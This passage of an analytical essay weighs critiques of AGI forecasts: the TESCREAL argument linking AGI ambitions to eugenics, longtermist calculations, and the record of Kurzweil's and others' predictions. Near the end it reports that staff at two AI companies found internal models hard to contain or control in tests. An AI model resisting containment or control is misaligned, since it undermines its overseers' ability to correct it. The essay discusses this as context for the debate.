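O'Sullivan says that his argument is not about whether superintelligence will arrive. He wants workers to have a say over the software that manages them and citizens to decide on uses such as predictive policing, and these proposals make sense either way. The AI Now Institute and Grba do dispute the forecast itself, on grounds unrelated to who profits from it. The institute cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely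 to produce AGI. This is a fair reason to doubt that the methods of that time would lead to it. Grba argues that nobody can predict a superintelligence without an agreed definition of intelligence. His objection is weaker, because people can check whether a machine does a particular job without agreeing on what intelligence is.

An executive who is raising billions for AGI gains if investors believe it is close, so his saying so is weaker evidence. But if O'Sullivan is right that the forecast attracts money and talent, it may help to bring about what it predicts, and his criticism would then give readers a reason to take the forecast more seriously.

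The charge most weakens Kurzweil's claim that these developments will be good. Grba finds it hard to believe that the companies would share their privileges with the rest of humanity. Kurzweil's answer depends on the market. In a passage Noonan quotes, he says "an open free market system" is the best environment for technology to embody widely held human values. Prices may well fall, as he told Lanier they would, but cheap access to a machine is different from owning a share of it. A translator who loses her job to an AI system still has no wages, even if she can use that system for a few pence a day.

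## Eugenics, extinction and the TESCREAL argument

Thomas feared that an economy run by machines would treat the least useful people as worthless. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian, think the movement to build AGI has ranked human beings from the start, and that it took this habit from eugenics, the attempt to breed better people. Their paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024, combines a historical argument about where the goal of AGI came from with an engineering argument about whether anyone could test such a machine. Either argument could be right without the other.

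Gebru and Torres had both seen the field from inside. Gebru worked on AI ethics at Google until 2020, when, by her account, the company fired her over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said she had resigned. Torres spent years among the longtermists, who think the far future matters more than almost anything happening now. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Gebru, Torres gives three reasons for leaving: they had begun to read scholars who weren't white men, found the philosophical arguments weaker than they had hoped, and learned how often movements that promised a utopia had turned violent.

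### The seven movements

TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres says the acronym began as a way to save space, because the paper repeatedly had to list the affiliations of people like Bostrom. The table follows Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online guide to the paper.

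| Movement | Central idea | Beginnings | The link to eugenics that Gebru and Torres allege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome human limits | Julian Huxley's essay of 1957; an organised movement from the late 1980s | Huxley was a leading eugenicist |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and order should expand without limit, guided by free markets | Max More and Tom Morrow's Extropy Institute, 1988 | Members ranked races by intelligence on the movement's mailing list |
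| Singularitarianism | Self-improving machines will transform human life | The word dates from 1991, Kurzweil's bestseller from 2005 | A fixation on intelligence |
| Cosmism | Minds should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel's manifesto, 2010 | Goertzel wanted "transhuman AGI", a successor to humanity |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI is among the most important things to reason about | Yudkowsky's website LessWrong, 2009 | A preoccupation with IQ |
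| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | The Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford, 2011 | The centre tested a way of scoring people partly by IQ |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future outweigh nearly everything else | Oxford philosophers, late 2010s | Present suffering can come to look trivial |

Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the TESCREAL bundle and longtermism the "galaxy brain" on top of it. Cosmism is the least familiar of the seven ideologies. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist, although the TESCREAL argument apparently makes him their ally.

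### Julian Huxley and the two waves

Francis Galton argued in 1869 that "judicious marriages" over several generations could produce a highly gifted race, and he coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. His followers wanted "fit" people to have more children and "unfit" people to have fewer or none. California sterilised people under a eugenics law from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used California's programme as a model. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave of eugenics. The second wave began once genetic engineering made it conceivable to change people within a single generation, and its supporters wanted individuals and parents, not the state, to decide.

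Huxley, a British biologist and the first head of UNESCO, connects the two waves. In his 1957 essay on transhumanism, he wrote that the human species can, if it wishes, "transcend itself". Globaia says he developed the idea while president of the British Eugenics Society, but he held that office from 1959 to 1962, after the essay. This error doesn't undermine the link, since he had supported eugenics for decades. At a London symposium in 1962, he warned that civilisation was becoming "dysgenic", meaning that its inherited qualities were declining, and called for new techniques of human reproduction. Huxley also wrote the introduction to the English translation of Teilhard's main book, which links him to the argument that transhumanism derives from Catholic mysticism.

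The connection between eugenics and transhumanism is real, but transhumanism has other sources too. Condorcet expressed hopes for longer life a generation before Galton was born. *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry by Torres, adds nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism, whose founder wanted science to raise the dead. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not draw on Huxley.

Even a direct line of descent from eugenics would prove little about whether the ideas are harmful now. Galton also developed the idea of statistical correlation, partly to study heredity, and epidemiologists who use it today are not practising eugenics. To show that something harmful was passed down with the ideas, Gebru and Torres have to say what was wrong with eugenics and then identify the same fault in the present-day ideas.

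One thing wrong with eugenics was compulsion, which most modern transhumanists reject. Torres replies that "liberal eugenics" would restrict freedom in practice. Thomas's argument about competition supports this, because parents who see other people's children getting an advantage may not feel free to refuse it. Eugenics was also wrong to rank people by their supposed worth. A treatment for deafness need not imply that deaf people are worth less, though many disability scholars think such treatments often do. A programme to raise everyone's intelligence more plainly implies that some people are worth less if its supporters also think clever people matter more.

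Torres found messages from 1996 on the Extropians' mailing list in which prominent members ranked races by intelligence. In one, Bostrom, then a student, asserted that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologised in 2023 and repudiated the message, but declined to give a view on whether genes contribute to differences between groups. According to a former member, the effective altruists' scoring system took points away from a candidate with an average IQ of 100. Other figures in the TESCREAL bundle have cited with approval the work of Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*.

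Critics also cite Bostrom's 2002 paper on threats to humanity, which lists "dysgenic pressures" alongside nuclear war. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Bostrom goes on to say that human evolution is far too slow for such pressures to matter before other developments make the question moot.

This evidence shows that racism and a preoccupation with IQ existed among some of the movements' leaders. It doesn't show that these attitudes are "pervasive", as Gebru and Torres say, because a collection of the worst remarks can't establish how common such attitudes are. It also doesn't explain why people wanted AGI. Before there was a transhumanist movement, the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, already aimed at machines that could do the kinds of thinking then reserved for people.

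### The critics' own family tree

A blogger has applied the same method to the critics. *Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, an Effective Altruism Forum post introducing the longer essay *The Great Idolatry*, argues that Gebru and Torres's complaints about millenarianism echo theological debates of the early and mid-twentieth century. It traces their outlook further back to Catholic and royalist Anglican polemics against Calvinism. In this account, Romantic reactionaries adopted it in the nineteenth century, and it moved from the political right to the left after the Second World War. The blogger calls the outlook R9PRESENTATIONALISM, an acronym in which the 9 stands for nine words beginning with P.

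One reader asked whether this was satire. Another doubted that secular intellectuals who find the Singularity silly were "covertly defending" one side of an old dispute about Christianity, and a third asked how to check the history. The blogger promised fuller references in later posts and said the claim applied only to the most vocal critics of technology, who might not know where their assumptions came from.

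Whether or not the history is right, rejecting Gebru's criticism of AI companies because of it would be the genetic fallacy, as would rejecting transhumanism because of Huxley. Workers in Kenya, for example, can find out whether a company underpaid them without knowing that history.

### One creed or one conversation

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of the paper, lists four properties that the seven movements are said to share: common roots and overlapping members, promises of both utopia and apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes, and enormous influence through rich supporters.

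The funding is easy to document. Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute. Thiel, Elon Musk and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn were early backers of DeepMind. Open Philanthropy, the main funder of effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million within about a year of its founding, including $500 million from companies run by Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who later went to prison for fraud. The connection to Musk's company xAI is looser. Globaia lists a $5.16 million Open Philanthropy grant under xAI, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose director advises xAI.

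James Hughes, the technoprogressive, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, object to the whole approach in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023). They accuse the critics of imagining a "toxic, reactionary bundle" promoted by a cabal. They share some of the critics' objections to the philosophies and to Silicon Valley's elites, but say the critics ignore the progressive wing of each philosophy. They argue that condemning all seven together discourages the left from thinking about the future just when it needs to. They made the case for a left-wing futurism again in *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Bungacast.

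Calling the paper a conspiracy theory is unfair, because a conspiracy theory needs a secret plan, and Gebru and Torres rely on published manifestos, public conferences and recorded grants. They also say that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views or even know about them. The objection that transhumanism has progressive wings is stronger. If socialists can be transhumanists, as Hughes, Bernal and Steinhoff show, then wanting to overcome human limits does not commit anyone to the politics of Thiel or Musk.

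The most careful reply is Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan compares Silicon Valley to American politics. Republicans and Democrats disagree about almost everything, but a medieval peasant would notice that both want elections, free speech and equal laws. Similarly, Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cost lives, yet both assume that human minds aren't special, that the future will soon get very strange, and that AI will largely determine it. Brennan thinks the acronym is useful for explaining these assumptions to outsiders, but that it is a mistake to treat everyone who accepts one of the seven ideas as if they accepted them all.

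Bostrom is connected with all seven movements, but he is an unusual case, so his example doesn't show how many of them a typical member is involved in. Someone would have to ask ordinary members of each movement what they think of the others to show that the seven form one creed. Gebru and Torres don't need a common creed to show that the movements influenced AI companies. It is enough that a small group of founders and donors held several of the ideas and acted on them, and the early history of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic supports this.

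The philosopher Seth Lazar complained that the TESCREAL account was highly polemical and left out many other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which doesn't address the missing strands. Companies also build general systems because one model that can write, translate and program is cheaper to sell than a separate product for each job.

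### From ancestry to harm

Gebru and Torres think the belief in AGI is already hurting people. Companies that want a machine that can do everything need vast amounts of data, electricity and cheap labour, and the people harmed often belong to groups that eugenicists despised. In 2023 *Time* reported that Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence so that OpenAI could filter out such text. LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images that developers used to train image generators, went offline in December 2023 after researchers found child sexual abuse material in it.

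These harms are real, but explaining them does not require an old faith in superior beings. Companies in many industries pay low wages for unpleasant work. Sama, the contractor that employed the Kenyan workers, also supplied moderators to Facebook, which was trying to clean up a social network rather than build AGI.

The case of Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, fits the argument better. Its chief technology officer reported that investors walked away because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although the large models performed poorly in those languages. The belief that one machine could do everything, and not just thrift, deprived a small, working system of money and left speakers of those languages with a large one that served them poorly.

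*Whose Safety?* (2026) extends the argument to race. It uses the Jamaican philosopher Sylvia Wynter's idea that Europeans made one kind of person, "Man", stand for all of humanity, and argues that the utopias in the TESCREAL bundle promise to free everyone but leave out Black and other marginalised people. This is close to Ali's objection to Geraci, and neither shows that the exclusion is why people believe in the vision. But it helps in judging whether Kurzweil's good outcome would be good for everybody.

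### A machine with no defined job

The engineering argument does not depend on this history. Engineers can work out what loads and winds to test a bridge against because they know what it is for. Gebru and Torres point out that an AGI is supposed to do any task in any circumstances, so nobody can write down what it is for or list all the conditions to test it in. No test can therefore show that it is safe.

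Gebru and Torres give the example of Galactica, a language model that Meta released in November 2022. Meta advertised that it could summarise academic papers and solve mathematical problems, among many other tasks. Users soon got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects such as the benefits of eating crushed glass, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days. Gebru and Torres conclude that developers should instead build "well-defined, well-scoped systems".

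Gebru and Torres's "The TESCREAL Bundle" correctly argues that no series of tests can certify a machine for every possible use. Testers can still look for particular dangers, such as whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, and a bad result is a good reason not to release it. A good result is weaker evidence, because the model may fail in a way that nobody thought to test. A defined purpose doesn't guarantee safety either. Face recognition has a very narrow purpose, yet Gebru mentions people whom the police falsely accused because a system misidentified them.

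Gebru and Torres's argument is about safety, so it gives no reason to doubt that machines will match people at most intellectual work. If they do, the argument makes it harder to defend Kurzweil's claim that this will be good. It also puts Gebru and Torres closer than either side likes to admit to some of their opponents, such as Yudkowsky, who says that nobody knows how to make sure a superintelligence is safe before switching it on, and that people therefore shouldn't build one.

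### Ten to the power of 58

The calculations in the TESCREAL bundle come from longtermism. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimates that the universe could support 10⁵⁸ human lives, nearly all of them in computer simulations. If someone reduced the risk of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰, which is far too little to measure, the expected gain would be 10¹⁸ lives (10⁵⁸ ÷ 10⁴⁰), more than a hundred million times the number of people now alive. On this reasoning, even a tiny contribution to preventing extinction outweighs almost anything that anyone does for the poor.

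Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two of the philosophers who systematised longtermism, wrote in 2019 that people evaluating an action could often, "in the first instance", ignore its effects over the first hundred or even thousand years. (Globaia's quotation leaves out "in the first instance".) Gebru thinks this suits billionaires very well, because it lets them believe that they are saving humanity and that what happens to the workers in their factories matters little. Torres adds that if the end is paradise, it is hard to say which means are ruled out.

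Brennan answers that hardly anyone acts on the arithmetic. Philosophers treat arguments from minuscule probabilities as paradoxes to resolve. Effective altruists talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument to a monstrous conclusion even when they can't say where it went wrong. Large donors in the movement also divide their money between present and future people. Brennan admits that members find it hard to explain why they stop following an argument at one point and not another. This supports Torres's worry more than Brennan allows, because people who can't explain why they stopped may not stop at the same point next time.

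But people can worry about AI without counting 10⁵⁸ future people. If there were a 1 per cent chance that a machine would kill everyone now alive, the expected loss would be about 83 million people, most of them poor. The size of that chance, whether 1 per cent, 20 per cent or practically nothing, is a factual question about machines. Brennan therefore says that the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts, and that someone who expects AI to kill everyone within thirty years will naturally worry more about it than about the climate.

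Later in the essay, however, Brennan says the disagreement is "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like, and accuses Torres of rejecting technological progress altogether. Torres had written that people should slow or completely halt innovation, and Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies who depend on machines. The question is fair, but this account of the disagreement is inconsistent with Brennan's earlier one. The earlier account is better, because people who want quite different futures can still agree about how likely a machine is to kill them.

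Longtermism doesn't favour one policy on AI. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, notes that longtermism can motivate criticism of AI because of its risks, or make the pursuit of AGI seem necessary for humanity's future.

### Fear as the other side of the promise

Gebru and Torres group people who warn that AI could kill everyone with those who forecast an AI utopia, and call the utopia and the apocalypse two sides of the same coin. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* traces AI's "boosters" and "doomers" to common origins. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, quotes Torres's judgement that effective altruists and those who want to accelerate AI have "more or less identical" visions of the future. They differ mainly about how likely AGI is to kill people on the way there.

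*Whose Safety?* says that the threat of apocalypse "animates" the quest to build AGI first. The best evidence for this is how two of the companies began, since the threat plainly motivated both. Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared what Google might do with DeepMind. Some of OpenAI's senior staff then left and founded Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was taking safety too lightly. Bostrom, whose book influenced Musk, likewise expects doom by default but thinks people should still build a superintelligence once they know how to align it with human values.

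Musk is Gebru's favourite example. She says he consistently warns of an apocalypse whenever someone else controls the leading company. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He announced his own company, xAI, in July, not the next day as Gebru says, but he had registered it about two weeks before the letter came out. The registration date supports her argument better than the date she gives.

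Critical theory can take the charge further, most obviously against Bostrom. Horkheimer and Adorno wrote that enlightenment is "mythical fear radicalized", meaning that people who once feared spirits came to fear anything outside their control. Bostrom's superintelligence fits this description closely. It pursues its goal with perfect efficiency but can't judge whether the goal is worth pursuing, and his answer to the danger is even more complete control. In 2017 the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made the related point that when Silicon Valley imagines such a machine, it is really describing capitalism, which already sacrifices everything to growth.

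The other half of the criticism comes from the American philosopher Judith Butler, who argues that societies treat some lives as grievable, so that their loss counts as a loss, and others as if they had never quite been lives. Bostrom wrote that from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst wars and epidemics were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". In Butler's terms, people who may never exist seem more grievable here than people who have died.

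This criticism is effective against the arithmetic but much less so against the warning of extinction, because Horkheimer and Adorno taught their readers to fear a machine that pursues a goal without judgement. If engineers can build one, the fear is justified, even if it also reveals something about capitalism. A person who thinks every life equally grievable also has a strong reason to prevent an event that would kill everyone.

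### Do the warnings sell the product?

Gebru also sees a commercial motive for the warnings. If OpenAI can make people believe that it has built something superintelligent, she says, they will want to use it. She points out that the company talked loudly about its systems' powers but quietly withdrew a tool that did a poor job of detecting AI-written text. The warnings may also draw attention away from ordinary misconduct. Asked about present harms such as surveillance, Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, replied that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter".

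Some cases fit the argument. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it. Newspapers reported that the model was too dangerous to release, and the episode made OpenAI famous. The company released the full version nine months later, having found no strong evidence of misuse.

The claim about distraction has less support. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested it in 2025 in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who read about AI catastrophes became more worried about them, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. The experiments measured public opinion, and legislators and donors may behave differently because their time and money are limited.

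Advertising also can't explain warnings from people with nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. In October 2025 tens of thousands of people, including Hinton, Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. Few of them probably had a stake in the promised paradise. A company is also unlikely to pay for the message of Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to stop the work by treaty. Yudkowsky would enforce the treaty with air strikes on illegal data centres if necessary.

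Torres also supports a moratorium, perhaps a permanent one. Brennan asks how anyone could enforce it without at least the threat of force, and calls it dishonest to criticise Yudkowsky for facing that question. In a later essay, *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (October 2026), Torres considers how people might resist a handover of power to machines, but says that they personally advocate only "debate and persuasion".

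In the same essay, Torres responds to the objection that many "doomers" want AI stopped by arguing that they want it stopped only for now. The rationalist writer Scott Alexander supports the AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until researchers can make it safe, and says that a permanent ban would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". In the plan's good outcome, people hand power to trustworthy machines, which Torres still considers a plan to replace humanity. Musk put the idea more bluntly that month, writing that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

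Torres is right that many people on both sides of the argument about how fast to build superintelligence hope for much the same future, and that the rest of humanity hasn't agreed to it. But Torres goes too far in saying that approximately all 8.3 billion people on Earth are against it, since nobody has asked them. The shared hope also matters less than Torres suggests to anyone deciding what to do now, because people can hope for the same future and still oppose each other today. A doctor who wants an unsafe drug off the market opposes the company selling it, even if the doctor hopes for a safe version in twenty years.

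### Inside the companies

Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. According to the report, both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others say training should stop. Staff are also debating whether the companies should keep future models for their own use. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

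A sceptic could read even this as advertising, since people also called GPT-2 "too powerful to release". But a company earns nothing from customers for a model it doesn't release, and both companies had already given up training time that autumn. A sceptic could also say the employees' fears are no surprise, because these companies attracted believers in the first place. Those fears, however, concern how particular models behaved in tests. The employees' reasons for joining can't change the test results, though they may affect how the employees interpret them.

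Outsiders can't easily check the interpretation because few of them have access to the models. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Gebru could agree, and add that if the companies keep their strongest models for themselves, the models' owners will be best placed to test them.

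## How the forecasts and the doubts have fared

In 2026, staff at two AI companies worried that their models were too powerful to release. Fourteen years earlier, several philosophers and scientists had argued that nobody had good reason to expect such machines. Critics charge that the forecasters believe more than the evidence allows. This charge is easier to check than the rest of the critics' case because many of the forecasts, and some of the doubts, came with dates.

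### Belief in the Singularity as faith

The computer scientist Amnon Eden and three colleagues collected arguments for and against the forecasts in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), and printed opponents' replies after many of the essays. The most sweeping attack in the book came from Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello (2012), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*. A fideist believes something momentous with little or no evidence. Bringsjord and his co-authors allowed the Singularity a whole century to arrive and still thought its believers were fideists. In their view, a rational person may believe in an unseen event of this size only after perceiving it directly, or on the strength of a valid argument whose premises are at least probable. They examined Good's argument in a version by Chalmers:

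1. People will create AI as intelligent as they are.
2. That AI will create AI more intelligent than people.
3. The more intelligent AI will create superintelligence.

The argument is valid, but they thought its premises were improbable. Nobody had ruled out that human minds can do something no ordinary computer can. They also pointed out that in 2012 a bright toddler could hold a better conversation than any machine, and no machine could write programs "at the level of a mediocre novice". They complained that believers couldn't say what a more-than-human intelligence would do, apart from run faster.

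Vinge replied that pure deduction is not much use outside mathematics, and that people who plan for an uncertain future consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He also thought the programming task sounded feasible with the computers of the day. Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist writer, saw no evidence that minds exceed ordinary computers. He suspected that critics began with a feeling that humans are special and then looked for arguments.

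Bringsjord and his co-authors set an odd standard. Nobody can perceive a future event, so every forecast has to take the second route, and there the standard may be too lenient. If each of the three steps has a 60 per cent chance of holding, given the steps before it, the chance that all three hold is 0.6³, or about 22 per cent. Someone who finds every step probable may therefore have good reason to doubt the conclusion. This is a fair warning to confident singularitarians, but someone who puts the chance at 22 per cent is not relying on faith.

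Proudfoot's *Software Immortals* (2012) focuses on the claim that people will live on as software. She argues that even if Kurzweil is right about computers and brain scanning, he still needs to explain what makes an upload the same person. If a person is exactly a certain pattern, any upgrade changes the pattern and so ends the person. Tipler requires only that the two patterns be sufficiently close, but this leads to a contradiction. Suppose one upgrade turns person A into B, and another turns B into C. A's pattern may be close enough to B's, and B's to C's, while A's is too far from C's. Then A is B and B is C, but A is not C. Proudfoot considers allowing "A is C" to be partly true, but doubts that this would be enough for anyone who hopes to escape death.

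She sees faith in how Kurzweil handles such problems, because he still holds that a person is a pattern despite his own puzzle about the copy, Ray 2. He would test an upload by whether it could convince a judge that it was the original, although he also says that no objective test can detect consciousness.

Francis Heylighen, a Belgian researcher on complex systems, called her logic "nitpicking" in his reply. He wrote that nearly everything about him had changed since he was five, but he was still the same person because his body and personality had changed continuously. This resolves the contradiction, which would otherwise apply to growing up too. By the same reasoning, someone might survive the gradual replacement of body parts, but it doesn't support Moravec's and Tipler's hope that future machines will simulate the dead, because death breaks the continuity. Every theory of personal identity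 has difficulties, so keeping one despite them need not be faith, though it is still a weak basis for telling people that they won't die.

Eden (2016) argues in *The Singularity Controversy* that the debate is worth having. He says critics often attack the plots of films in which robots hate people, while serious writers fear machines that are indifferent to us, as a road builder is to an anthill. He says critics also confuse two forecasts, one about machines that surpass people and another about people who surpass their own biology. Eden is right to separate them, and most of the resemblance to religion is in the second. But the question can be worth debating even if nobody knows the answer, and he was wrong to suggest that experts largely agreed on when human-level AI would arrive.

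### Do forecasters choose dates that would save them?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, showed that experts disagreed widely about when machines would reach human-level abilities. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and those dates often differed by fifty years.

They used these dates to test the "Maes–Garreau law", which says that people expect a wonderful technology to arrive just in time to save them from death. The idea goes back to Pattie Maes, an MIT computer scientist. She is said to have listed the people who had publicly predicted uploading and found that each expected it at around the age of seventy. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, nobody kept her data.

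Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts used a different test of whether forecasters' dates reflected a hope that AI would rescue them. If so, older forecasters should expect AI sooner, but the correlation between age and predicted waiting time was −0.017, which is practically zero.

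These results refute the law as a claim about human-level AI, but they don't rule out wishful thinking. A forty-year-old who expects AI in twenty years counts as evidence against the law because his date falls long before his likely death, but he still expects to live to see it. AI Impacts also notes that human-level AI would not in itself save anyone's life. Wishful thinking should be more visible in forecasts of uploading, but the only evidence on those is Maes's list, which is lost. Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045, so his hope of seeing his forecast come true depends on a second forecast, about medicine.

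Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters favoured dates 16 to 25 years away, which made up about a third of all predictions. They also reported that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions, but *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced this finding to a misread spreadsheet. The column they had taken for a list of experts recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date, so Good, Moravec and Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong sorted the forecasters again, 54 per cent of the predictions by AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent of those by other AI researchers. AGI researchers may know more, or optimists may be more likely to enter the field, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

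### Kurzweil's marks

Kurzweil's forecasts are easier to test than most because *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described life in 2009 and 2019 in detail. In 2010 he published his own scores for the predictions for 2009. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong had volunteers rate the same predictions on a five-point scale from true to false, and in 2020 he did the same for the 2019 predictions.

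| Who did the scoring | Year predicted | Statements counted | True or nearly true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 2009 | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, second count | 2009 | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine assessors | 2009 | 172 | 42% |
| Volunteers from the website Youtopia | 2009 | 172 | 30% |
| 34 assessors in 2020 | 2019 | 105 | about 24% |

Part of the difference comes from how people count predictions. Suppose nine of Kurzweil's predictions take one sentence each and come true, while a tenth fails and takes six sentences that all depend on one invention. Counting by invention gives him 9 out of 10, or 90 per cent, while counting by sentence gives him 9 out of 15, or 60 per cent. Splitting a prediction into parts can also raise his score. He wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional, and one assessor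 marked the first half false and the second half true.

Vague wording also affects how the predictions are scored. A reader of Armstrong's results suspected that Kurzweil said "typical" where other people would say "common", and that he counted a chip with several processors as several computers. Kurzweil also included 12 predictions in his second total as "essentially correct" because they were only slightly late. The assessors may not have known about the latest products.

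Armstrong's two groups of volunteers gave different scores, so none of these scores can be treated as the right one. But Kurzweil scored himself more than twice as high as either group did, which is a reason to give less weight to his confidence in later forecasts. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* points out that he also had businesses that depended on his credibility, including Singularity University, which charged $15,000 for nine days of executive training.

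Armstrong considered even 30 per cent accuracy much better than chance, because many of the predictions were quite specific. But that doesn't show whether other well-informed people in 1999 would have done as well. Some predictions were also easy, such as the one the assessors rated most accurate for 2019, that the human underclass would continue to be an issue. Many of the predictions depended on computers becoming cheaper, so they were likely to succeed or fail together.

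The pattern of errors is more informative than the totals. The assessors unanimously rejected five of the predictions for 2019, all about lifelike contact through virtual reality. Another reader thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. For example, massively parallel neural networks were in wide use by 2019, and phones could translate ordinary conversation. Some of Kurzweil's defenders say he is right about what will happen but his dates are too early, by ten years or perhaps by a factor of two. A single correction of this kind doesn't fit his record, because his forecasts were roughly on time for software but not for medicine.

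### The bet with Mitch Kapor

In 2002 Kapor bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Each man put up $10,000, and the money goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Under their rules, three judges each hold two-hour typed conversations with the machine and with three people. To pass, the machine must convince at least two judges that it is human and do at least as well as two of the three people when the judges rank all four by how human they seem.

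The bet was still open in December 2026, though machines had already passed easier tests. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists in San Diego, gave judges five minutes to chat with a person and a machine at once. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of young person, the judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. The bet's test lasts two hours, which gives a judge far more chances to notice that a machine is making up details such as its childhood.

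Kapor argued that people talk as they do because they have bodies and have lived human lives, and that a machine could not imitate this for long. He might win the bet for that reason even if machines were by then doing most people's jobs. AI companies have little reason to build a machine that hides its abilities and pretends to have a human body, so the bet tests imitation better than it tests the claim that machines will match people at most intellectual work.

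### Proofs and exam questions

Armstrong and Sotala wrote that hard work is fairly predictable but insight is not. Their example of something nobody could put a date on was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians proved it with AI in November 2026.

It was one of several such results that year. An internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. An internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, according to *Has an artificial intelligence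 solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026).

Scores on broader tests also rose quickly. In January 2025, Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of difficult questions from many academic fields, and the best model answered 8 per cent correctly. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2 per cent on the same test for a model that could use tools (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

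These results answer the complaint that believers couldn't say what a more-than-human intelligence would do. In mathematics, it settles questions that had defeated the best human specialists. But much intellectual work has no equivalent of a proof checker or an exam's answer key. A manager who decides which product to drop, for example, may not learn for years whether she was right. Kurzweil's first claim has held up very well where answers are easy to check, but the evidence is thinner elsewhere.

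Kurzweil's date of 2029 looks much better than it did in 2012. Good's twentieth-century date failed, as did Yudkowsky's 1996 forecast of a Singularity in 2021. Vinge's range runs until 2030. With 95 forecast dates spread over more than a century, some were bound to land close, so a near miss or even a hit by one forecaster proves little about his method. Kurzweil deserves more credit than a lucky guesser, because he derived 2029 from a published trend and kept to it for a quarter of a century. He was less successful in predicting how it would happen, because engineers have got this far by training large networks on text instead of copying the brain.

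### Faster research, but no explosion so far

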